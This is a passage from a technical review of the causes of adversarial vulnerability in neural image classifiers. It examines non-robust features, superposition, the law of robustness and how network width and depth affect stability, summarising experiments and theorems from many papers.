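This may only partly apply to photographs, because the theorem assumes points spread evenly over a sphere and real images are not distributed that way. The hypothetical error set described earlier shows that errors on MNIST could be about five times further away than those of an ordinary network, at a similar error rate. Adversarial training has also made networks more robust without lowering their test error, which would be impossible on the spheres for a network already at the limit. So geometry may make robustness difficult on real images, but existing classifiers are far more fragile than it requires.

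### Patterns that are useful but fragile

The most influential alternative to overfitting comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain faint patterns that people can't see but that really do help to predict the label. A *feature* f is any number computed from the input. With labels y of +1 or −1, it is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the adversary's worst change δ:

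useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose a classifier gets two measurements of each animal, both normally distributed and independent of each other. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The first measurement alone gives 84% accuracy and the second alone gives 98%. The best possible classifier combines them as

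score = x₁ + 40x₂

and is right 98.7% of the time. A typical cat scores 1 + 4 = 5. If an adversary lowers x₂ by 0.2, the score falls by 8 to −3 and the classifier answers "dog". The same change to x₁ would lower the score by only 0.2.

This classifier has two weights, and no amount of extra data would change them. It is fragile because achieving the highest possible accuracy requires using the second measurement. Ignoring that measurement would make the classifier much harder to fool but lower its accuracy by about 15 points. Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for normally distributed data, where the fragility of the best-fitting model depends only on the true distribution.

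Their main experiment tests whether real adversarial examples contain such patterns:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog, and alter the image slightly until the classifier gives that answer.
3. Relabel the altered image with the wrong class. To a person, the new training set consists of mislabelled pictures.
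4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures only, and test it on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The new network learned something useful from the alterations, which suggests that they did not merely exploit accidents of the first classifier. It classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the researchers had chosen the wrong classes at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. They then chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, got the same wrong label. A network that learned from what people can see would give that label to every dog in the test set, but the new network was still right 43.7% of the time. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, it was right 87.9% of the time with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

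This is strong evidence against overfitting as the cause of ordinary adversarial examples, because we would not expect a spike around one mislabelled training image to help a different network recognise new photographs. The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks that learn from similar data pick up the same faint patterns, so an alteration that imitates those patterns fools all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first classifier's adversarial examples.

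Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples carry no such information. He altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still classified them correctly. Only 0.8% of these images fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks, although almost all of them fooled the original network. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network learned from their visible content rather than the alterations, and got 2.5% of the test images right, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks of the same size.

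He also gave a case in which overfitting clearly is the cause. In his task with white and black images, he added a little pixel noise, gave 10% of the images the wrong label, and trained a standard network on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01 could then make the network misclassify almost every test image, although a simple linear rule withstands changes of almost 0.9. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

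In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept both results. They had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing other flaws therefore won't eliminate the problem. They add that their explanation of transfer predicts that there will be examples that don't transfer and that models learn nothing from. The later *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates examples that come from useful features from those that don't, and calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. Such bugs could come from overfitting, but they could also be left over from the random weights at the start of training, given how unstable random networks are.

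Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how real the faint patterns are. They built image sets containing only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways, one using labels and the others using tasks that need none, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could name the objects from what each network had learned, and divided that by the accuracy obtained from normal images. In the worst of the four cases, the resulting score on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134 respectively.

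Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work mostly for networks trained with labels. They also weaken a finding by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training on images containing only robust features produces a robust network, which had suggested that the data alone determine robustness. Li and colleagues tested such networks with stronger attacks and found only limited robustness, which almost vanished with other training methods.

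Their criticism matters for attempts to trace fragility to the images alone, but it gives little support to the overfitting view. Even a shortcut that works only for labelled training still helps the network classify test images it has never seen, which a memorised quirk of the training data would not do.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

Another possible cause of instability is the way networks store what they have learned. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of its internal activity. If the network has more features than this space has dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap, which is called *superposition*. ResNet-18, for example, has to tell apart ImageNet's 1,000 classes using an internal representation with 512 dimensions.

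Suppose feature i is active with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, of length 1. When a later part of the network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "wheel" by 0.1. An adversary who activates each of them at strength 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "wheel", as much as if a wheel were fully present. These features don't have to be related to wheels, which could explain why adversarial alterations look like noise.

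Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes fragility by varying it in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features when each one is rarer in the data, so they varied superposition by changing how often features occurred. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the network arranges features in opposite pairs. To test the reverse, they trained the networks adversarially, which made them more robust. These networks packed in fewer features, and their features overlapped about half as much on average as those in ordinary networks.

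In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network. They couldn't measure superposition directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of the classifier, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. Strong attacks on the ordinary classifier also raised the number of active features in its last stage from about 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many features at once. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that their evidence from ResNet-18 doesn't show how large its share is.

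Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the account more exact. In their artificial task, each group of inputs provides evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence, so the correct answer for an altered input is always known. The network has to pass everything through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. From the overlaps between the classes, they calculated the most damaging alteration for each input. A standard attack found almost the same alterations, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and a random direction would give 0.

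When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. Every alteration that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

They also used the task to study when attacks transfer between networks. When the features occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the features in a fixed circular order, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Like the linear and fragile-feature explanations, this one attributes transfer to something that networks learn in common from the data, but it also predicts when transfer will fail.

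The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of networks trained on CIFAR-10, then compared each attack's effect on the classes not involved in it with the effect predicted from the overlaps between classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with the wider layer, but interference between classes explained little of their pattern. These results agree with the researchers' conclusion that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

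The result for networks without a narrow layer fits poorly with the overfitting view. Weight decay is a standard remedy for overfitting, but it also makes a network use fewer of its dimensions. As the researchers strengthened it twentyfold, the number of dimensions that accounted for nearly all the variation in activity fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerability. However, the correlation concerns the pattern of the attacks, not how many succeed. Galloway and colleagues' small networks with strong weight decay were more robust than ordinary ones, so the net effect probably varies.

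Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features worth storing. He used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity he tested, while ordinarily trained networks kept every feature at two of those levels.

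The perfect match is less surprising than it looks, because the strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones. When each feature is present a tenth of the time, the attack is about five times as large as the value of a weak feature, so a network under attack would gain almost nothing by storing one. Elimadi also chose levels of rarity at which adversarial training was already known to make networks drop more features. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but nobody has yet confirmed it in a real classifier.

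### How the explanations fit together, and what they imply about size

The third premise is false as a general claim. Models that have nothing to memorise, or lack the capacity to memorise, are also unstable, and ordinary attacks on image classifiers largely exploit patterns that hold for new images. Nakkiran's black and white images show that overfitting alone can cause instability, but not that it usually does.

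Most of the other explanations are compatible with one another. Images contain faint patterns that predict the label, and training for average accuracy rewards a network for using them. Because the network is nearly linear around each input, small changes to many pixels add up, and if its features overlap, the overlaps help determine which combination of changes does the most damage. Gorton and Lewis propose that overlapping features also explain the relabelling experiment. They argue that an attack activates many features that are each useful, so a network trained on the altered images learns something real. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attack finds whichever weakness needs the smallest change. A network can therefore have several weaknesses, and removing one may just expose the next.

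The explanations conflict only when someone presents one as the whole cause. The cat-and-dog classifier with two measurements and two weights is fragile even though it has no superposition. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, all the features are equally reliable, and the network becomes fragile only when it has too few dimensions for them.

The explanations also have different implications for larger networks trained in the ordinary way:

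| Explanation | Expected effect of a larger network |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | More failures, unless regularisation increases too |
| Near-linearity | Little change from width alone; more input values make small changes more harmful |
| High-dimensional geometry | Improvement only as average error falls, and then very slowly |
| Fragile features | Little improvement, since training still rewards the use of fragile patterns |
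| Superposition | Improvement, if dimensions increase faster than the features stored in them |

If superposition causes the instability, the network is too small for what it has learned, which is the opposite of the overfitting view. This agrees with the law of robustness, though the reasoning is quite different. But the condition in the table may not hold, because a larger network could use its extra dimensions to store more features, which would still overlap. Gorton and Lewis expect a trade-off, because superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, and removing superposition to make the network robust would remove that advantage.

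Only the overfitting view implies that extra parameters are harmful in themselves, so researchers can test that view directly by making networks wider while keeping the data and training method the same.

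## Whether more parameters make a network more stable

In most experiments, widening a network without changing its data or training method has made it more stable, at least once it was large enough to interpolate. The overfitting view predicts the opposite. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness suggests why width might help, since a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. But the law only limits how smooth a small model can be, and later theorems describe models with plenty of parameters that are still unstable.

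### Why a smooth fit to noisy labels takes so many parameters

Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples with d input values each, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². If the model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by ε or more, it must have fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every such model then satisfies, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

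Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) √(nd/p)

This assumes that inputs have a length of about 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072. Leaving out constants and the noise factor gives these lower limits:

| Parameters | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 154 million | 1 |

With a Lipschitz constant of 55, the output could go from 0 to 1 over about 2% of an image's length. The table shows how the limit changes with size, but not the limit's true value. The formal theorem has large constants, and even if a tenth of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong, 50,000 examples would be too few to meet its conditions.

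The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all random inputs. For a function with Lipschitz constant L and any distance t,

P[ |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / 2cL²)

where c depends on the distribution. If d is 3,072 and both c and L are 1, the output differs from its average by more than 0.1 at most about 4 times in 10 million. Points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube satisfy isoperimetry, as do normally distributed points. Photographs fit the description less well, because their average brightness is a smooth function of the pixels and varies a lot. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, for example one for each kind of picture.

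The proof works by counting functions. In the simplest case, each label is +1 or −1 at random, so a function that fits the data has to be near +1 at about half the points and near −1 at the others. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L can often be near only one of these values, and it is near the other with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). So the chance that one particular function fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For CIFAR-10 and L = 10, that is one in e^1,500,000. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so p must be at least nd/L² for one of them to be likely to fit. Equivalently, L must be at least √(nd/p).

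Training a large network and then shrinking it does not avoid the limit, which depends on the number of parameters that remain, apart from a logarithmic factor for the size of the original network.

The theorem also needs label noise. Nakkiran's all-white and all-black images have no label noise. The sum of the pixels separates them smoothly with only 3,072 weights, however many images there are. For real data, Bubeck and Sellke tentatively count the hard part of the task as noise. On MNIST, this would be the few percent of images that reasonable models get wrong. They also point out that stopping training before the model fits the noise could avoid the limit.

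A simple construction comes close to the limit. It stores every training example and places a smooth bump around it, with a height equal to the example's label, that falls to zero at a distance of 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so no bump affects another example's label. The model needs d + 1 numbers per example, or 154 million for CIFAR-10, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with the number of examples or dimensions. But a new random point is also more than 1 away from all the stored examples, so the model outputs 0 there and is useless for prediction, even though it is smooth and fits every label.

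The law also concerns only the point where the model is steepest, which may be far from any real input. A model can fit noisy data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small.

### How many dimensions the data really have

The table counts every pixel value as a separate dimension, but neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so images vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke show that if the data lie on a suitably curved surface within the input space, the surface's dimension can replace d. With fewer dimensions, a smooth function can vary more between random inputs, so it is more likely to match the noise by chance. If CIFAR-10 images varied in only 30 ways, every limit in the table would be about ten times lower, and 1.5 million parameters could be enough for a Lipschitz constant of 1.

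Published estimates put the dimension of the MNIST data slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke use a range of 15 to 150, partly because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. They therefore predict that a smooth fit needs about 1 million to 10 million parameters. They compare this with experiments in which Madry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to resist attacks. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, but they consider their prediction far better than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which gives 60,000. However, the jump at 200,000 is closer to 60,000 than to 1 million.

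They estimate that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of 2021. They suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because networks are too small. This estimate assumes 14 million images and about 2,000 dimensions. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions, and the usual training set has only 1.2 million photographs. Multiplying those two numbers gives an nd of 48 million. Many ImageNet classifiers have more parameters than that and are still fragile, so either the relevant dimension is much higher than 40 or size is not the main obstacle.

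In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the isoperimetry assumption. For any distribution of inputs with length at most 1, they proved a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of order ε√(n/p), without the factor d. By this formula, 50,000 parameters could be enough for a Lipschitz constant of 1 on CIFAR-10. They infer that about as many parameters as examples may be enough for a smooth fit. But a limit that holds for every distribution is likely to be weak for many of them, and the stronger limit still applies to data that satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues stress that extra parameters are necessary but not sufficient.

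They also proved a lower limit of order n^(1/d) that applies to models of any size. In a space with few dimensions, adding examples puts them closer together, and a model that fits two close examples with different noisy labels must have a steep slope between them. For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 37 in three dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072. The full formula divides this by more than 750, so the limit is too low to matter in practice for images. But in principle, with enough data in few dimensions, no model of any size can fit the noise smoothly.

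*Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further extensions of the law, including one by Das and colleagues that covers common loss functions for classification.

### The average distance to a different answer

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of a classifier's stability, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger but leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use *class stability*, written S(f), which is the average margin over random inputs.

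Their main theorem covers any finite set of classifiers. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set, which is roughly the number of parameters. Suppose the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, p is at least n, and no classifier in the set has an average error below R\*, either because the labels are noisy or because the set is too limited. Then, with enough data and high probability, every classifier whose training error is below R\* by ε or more satisfies, apart from constants,

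S(f) ≤ (1/ε) √(p/(nd))

provided d is large. Leaving out the factor 1/ε as well, the average margin on CIFAR-10 can be at most about 2% of an image's length with 50,000 parameters and 10% with 1.5 million. This is more informative than the Lipschitz version, because it implies that small models that fit the noise have short margins on average, and not just one steep place somewhere.

Networks with continuously adjustable weights form an infinite set. For these, the theorem instead limits the score's average distance from the point where the answer changes, divided by the Lipschitz constant. Class stability can be larger than this ratio but never smaller, so an upper limit on the ratio does not limit class stability.

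Von Berg and colleagues also measured stability in networks of different widths. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths up to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They compared only networks that reached at least 99% training accuracy, so they left out the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network of width 128, which had not done so after 400 epochs. They estimated each margin by attacking the input with gradually larger changes until the network's answer changed, a method that can overestimate the margin.

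Stability rose with width and then levelled off, roughly as test accuracy did. It also rose with width in MNIST networks whose units apply a step function, which are not smooth. The wider networks fitted the same data at least as easily as the narrower ones, yet their predictions were harder to change.

The researchers expected the levelling off. Even the best possible classifier has a limited average margin, because images of different classes are a limited distance apart, and a network can exceed that margin only by making more mistakes. But the CIFAR-10 networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%, far below the best possible, so the researchers applied the argument to the best classifier that a fully connected network can represent. The widest eight-layer network had about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd, so stability levelled off well before the network reached the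 size at which the law, ignoring constants, would allow a smooth fit.

The low accuracy also matters because class stability doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A classifier that labels every picture a cat has unlimited stability. In these experiments accuracy rose along with stability, so the networks were not simply becoming less responsive to their inputs, but a longer average margin is not the same as higher robust accuracy.

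### Measured slopes in trained networks

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimated the Lipschitz constant of trained networks, which is a network's steepest slope. The exact constant is too hard to compute, so they calculated a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the steepest slope at any training example. The upper bound is the product of the layers' constants, which Szegedy and colleagues also calculated for AlexNet. The lower bound is the better guide to the true constant. In a small two-dimensional problem, the bounds were 136 and 389, and a search over a million points found a steepest slope of 144. For ResNet50, a much deeper network trained on ImageNet, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower one.

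Training makes networks much steeper. On a simplified version of MNIST, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training in a network of width 256 and 40-fold in one of width 65,536.

They then trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Both bounds and the test loss rose until the networks were just wide enough to interpolate the training data, then fell. The same pattern appeared in other kinds of network, on other datasets, and with a squared-error loss. Squared error ties the scores to fixed targets, so a general shrinking of the scores is unlikely to explain the fall.

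The experiments with label noise are the closest to the overfitting argument. Khromov and Singh randomised between 0% and 100% of CIFAR-10's labels. At every noise level, the steepest slope rose and then fell as the networks became wider, and very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did. At a fixed width, adding noise made the network steeper up to some level and flatter beyond it. They explain that a network with too much noise to memorise falls back on a smoother function.

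Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found a similar rise and fall at about the same time that correlated strongly with test error. They related it to the curvature of the loss around the trained weights and to how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

These results contradict the prediction that extra parameters are harmful in themselves. The prediction holds only for networks too small to interpolate their training data comfortably, which become steeper as they grow. But neither study shows how many adversarial examples disappear as the slope falls. A smoother network can also be wrong over a larger area, as very large networks were around mislabelled images in the experiments on smooth interpolation.

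### Why enough parameters may not be enough

The measurements show that training can use extra parameters to produce a smoother function, but the law doesn't guarantee that it will. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, looked for cases in which having enough parameters does guarantee a smooth function. They compared two simplified versions of a two-layer network. In a *random features* model, the first layer keeps its random starting weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. In *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) regression, training adjusts the first-layer weights in a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights.

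They defined sensitivity as the slope at a new input multiplied by the input's length. A robust model's sensitivity should stay roughly constant as the number of examples, n, and the number of dimensions, d, grow. For random features, they proved that sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however many parameters the model has. With 50,000 examples, n^(1/6) is about 6, and it grows tenfold for every millionfold increase in data. For NTK regression with suitable units and p parameters, sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the limit in the law of robustness. Whether extra parameters make a model more robust therefore depends on the kind of model.

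Both results assume isoperimetry and inputs of equal length centred on zero. The negative result also assumes noisy labels, many more units than examples or input values, and a number of examples that grows more slowly than d^1.5. The units' average slope must not be zero, which holds for common choices such as tanh (an S-shaped function) and smoothed versions of ReLU.

The positive result holds only for units that give the same output for x and −x, such as units that square their input, which excludes ReLU and tanh. The proof also requires the number of units to be at most on the order of the number of input values. Robustness requires at least about as many units as examples, so the guarantee covers only datasets with at most about as many examples as input values. CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many examples as input values.

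The choice of unit also mattered in experiments. In NTK regression on artificial data, sensitivity kept falling as the model grew if the units squared their input, but levelled off at a value about ten times higher with tanh units. The difference was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, proved a result that seems more discouraging. There are classification tasks for which accurate and stable networks exist, but training a ReLU network with a fixed number and width of layers always produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable. More precisely, for certain tasks and data distributions, if there are enough training and validation examples, all of the following are true with high probability:

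1. Some network of the chosen size classifies every example correctly.
2. Every network of that size gives wrong outputs on at least q of the examples after a tiny change to at most two input values. The same change works for all q examples.
3. A network of a different size classifies every example correctly and still does so after any sufficiently small change.

Apart from a constant, the number of examples needed is

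[ q (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) … ]^(3/2)

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers. For Szegedy and colleagues' digit network, with two layers of 200 units, this is about 8 million examples even if q is only 1, whereas MNIST has 60,000 training images. For eight layers of 256 units, it is about 10²⁹. The promised stability is also slight, because the change that the third network is sure to withstand shrinks with at least the fourth power of the number of examples. The theorem establishes that such tasks exist, but not that recognising photographs is one of them.

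Bastounis and colleagues conclude that stable networks exist but deep learning doesn't find them. The part of their theorem behind the second claim covers every network of the chosen size, trained or not, so training misses the stable network because that network has a different size. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind the law of robustness, that a network of fixed size can become too small as the data grow. It leaves open whether training would find a stable solution in a large enough network.

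A separate theorem in the same paper does concern training methods. For some standard training problems, nearly optimal networks exist, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can find them with probability above one half.

### Gwern's case for much larger networks

Gwern cites the law of robustness to support the proposal to train much larger networks on small datasets. The language models would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, but would train on only about 100 million words of text. At 100 trillion parameters, that is a million for every word. To prevent memorisation, the developer would regularise heavily, mainly by repeatedly raising and lowering the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Gwern hopes this would push the network out of solutions based on memorised facts and shortcuts and into one that generalises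 as people do and is immune to adversarial examples.

Gwern calls the proposal speculative and says that there is essentially no research on training language models of this size. The network would also probably do badly on ordinary benchmarks until late in training, which makes the idea hard to test because a poor result could always mean that training had stopped too soon.

The law of robustness gives the proposal less support than Gwern suggests. Gwern thinks networks are fragile because they divide the input space with too few straight boundaries, which fit poorly where the true boundary curves. Bubeck and Sellke's proof doesn't involve straight boundaries, and applies to almost any model with bounded parameters. It also assumes that the model fits noise in its training data. If a model ignores the noise, the law doesn't require it to be large, and Gwern expects the proposed network to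 memorise very little. The suggestion that language models need 100 trillion parameters draws on Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for ImageNet, which depends heavily on the assumed number of dimensions.

Gwern also thinks even a tiny network might be robust if training led it to the right solution, and suggests testing this with small networks on CIFAR-10, which would take only one graphics processor. If such a network resisted strong attacks without losing accuracy, that would be evidence that the training method matters more than the number of parameters.

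## Whether greater depth makes a network more stable

Extra depth has a less consistent effect on stability than extra width. Layers, unlike units within a layer, work in sequence, so each layer can enlarge a disturbance that earlier layers have already enlarged. In experiments, deeper networks have been less stable, more stable or about the same, depending on their starting weights, the amount of data and the training method.

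### How a change grows from layer to layer

If each layer multiplies a small change in its input by a factor g, then L layers multiply it by gᴸ. Over 100 layers, the change grows by a factor of about 13,800 if g is 1.1, but only about 2.7 if g is 1.01. Doubling the number of layers squares these factors, to about 190 million and 7.3.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overstate a network's steepest slope, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. If one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 4 but every change keeps its original size. This is one reason the product for ResNet50 was so far above the steepest slope Khromov and Singh measured.

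A large gain isn't always harmful, since a classifier has to enlarge the differences between cats and dogs. The classifier becomes less stable only if harmful changes grow faster than the scores that separate the classes.

### How designers keep the gain close to 1

Very deep networks were once hard to train, because signals that grow or shrink at every layer soon become too large or too small to use. *Residual connections* partly solved this problem. They add each block's input to its output, so the block only has to compute a correction:

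new activity = old activity + correction

The corrections can still build up. In a simple linear network with random weights, each correction is about as long as the activity it is added to and roughly at right angles to it. Each block therefore multiplies the activity's length by about √2, and 100 blocks multiply it by about 10¹⁵.

*Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes Depth-μP, which multiplies each correction by a/√L, where L is the number of blocks and a is a constant. If a is 1 and there are 100 blocks, each correction is a tenth as long as before, and the length grows by a factor of only 1.6. With 1,000 blocks, the total growth is almost the same.

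Training needs a separate adjustment because it pushes the blocks in related directions. A hundred random contributions of size 0.1 partly cancel and add up to about 1, but a hundred aligned ones add up to 10. Depth-μP therefore also makes the weight changes proportional to 1/√L. Yang and colleagues show that, with the multiplier in place, activity explodes in very deep networks if the weight changes shrink more slowly than this, and the networks learn almost nothing if the changes shrink faster. They used Depth-μP to train networks of thousands of blocks. It works less well when each block contains two or more layers, as in the transformers used for language models, where the best settings still shift with depth.

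This kind of stability concerns training. It keeps a network's activity at a moderate size, but it doesn't ensure that inputs are far from others that get a different answer. In Bubeck and colleagues' random networks, the outputs neither exploded nor vanished, yet a small change to the input could still change the answer.

Residual connections may also make answers more stable. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared residual networks with plain chains of layers that had the same depth, width and number of parameters. The residual networks usually resisted attacks better. The exceptions were some networks with three or four units per block. Their training loss reached zero so quickly that the weights stopped changing before the stage of training when robustness normally rose most.

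### How the starting weights change the effect of depth

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied how width, depth and the size of the random starting weights affect a measure they call *perturbation stability*:

P(f, ε) = E ‖∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x̂)‖

Here x̂ is a random point within distance ε of the input x. The formula estimates how much the output changes between the two points, averaged over inputs, random shifts and starting weights. Despite the name, a larger value means a less stable network.

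Their theory covers *lazy training*, in which a network fits its data although its weights barely move from their starting values. For a fully connected ReLU network with L layers of width m, d input values and o outputs, they proved that, apart from a constant,

P(f, ε)/ε ≤ √(L³m/d) · exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

This holds for *He initialisation*, a common way of setting the starting weights. For MNIST, d is 784 and o is 10, which gives these limits:

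| Width | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The limit for ten layers rises with width and then falls. Depth changes the limit a lot in the narrower networks but hardly at all once the width is far above L³. These are upper limits, so a network with a higher limit isn't necessarily less stable.

With *LeCun initialisation*, which gives the starting weights half the variance that He initialisation does, the limit has an extra factor of (1/√2)^(L−2). For ten layers that is 1/16, so depth now appears to help. The extra factor arises because ReLU units discard about half the signal's energy at each layer, and LeCun initialisation, unlike He initialisation, doesn't make up for the loss.

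This apparent benefit is at least partly an effect of scale. Dividing every weight in a He network by √2 produces a LeCun network. Because these networks have no offsets, the division shrinks all the outputs by the same factor and leaves every answer unchanged. Before training, the two networks are therefore equally easy to fool, although the LeCun network has a much lower P. Training may create real differences, but we can't use P to distinguish them from a change of scale. Zhu and colleagues also note that deep LeCun networks are hard to train because the signal shrinks.

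Their experiments on MNIST used widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10. As the theory suggests, P first rose and then fell with width, and it rose with depth under He initialisation but fell with depth under LeCun initialisation. They also trained two-layer networks from much smaller starting weights, so that the weights moved a lot during training. These networks had a lower P than lazily trained ones, and it fell steadily with width. The results on depth cover only lazy training, so they may not carry over to networks whose weights change substantially.

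### Adding layers when there is very little data

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, asked whether the effects of size come from the training method or the network's design. They compared networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with networks whose weights they drew at random, keeping a random network only if it classified every training example correctly. Random guessing gets all of 16 two-class examples right only once in 65,536 attempts, so they could use no more than 32 training images at a time.

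Wilson relied on earlier experiments of this kind to argue that the training method hardly matters. Peleg and Hein traced one such result to badly chosen starting weights, which were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as a network fitted the data, and training nearly stopped. Networks trained this way on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 were right on about 83% of test images, the same as random networks. With standard starting weights, trained networks reached 96.3%.

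They then varied the size of three kinds of network, including a small residual one. To compare margins fairly, they divided the difference between a network's two scores by its steepest slope at any training or test image. Unlike P, this ratio doesn't change when all the scores shrink by the same factor.

Wider networks trained by gradient descent had larger margins and higher test accuracy. Width made little difference to accuracy among the random networks, so the training method must have been responsible for most of the improvement. But even the narrowest network predicted well when trained on 400 images, which shows that it has good settings that training on a few images fails to find.

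Extra depth shrank the margins of both trained and random networks. Random networks always predicted worse as they became deeper, and trained ones either predicted worse or didn't improve. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training images, which suggests they tend to compute more complicated functions. Peleg and Hein describe this as classical overfitting and attribute it to the networks' design, because it occurred with and without training. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better when there is enough data.

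### Trading width for depth

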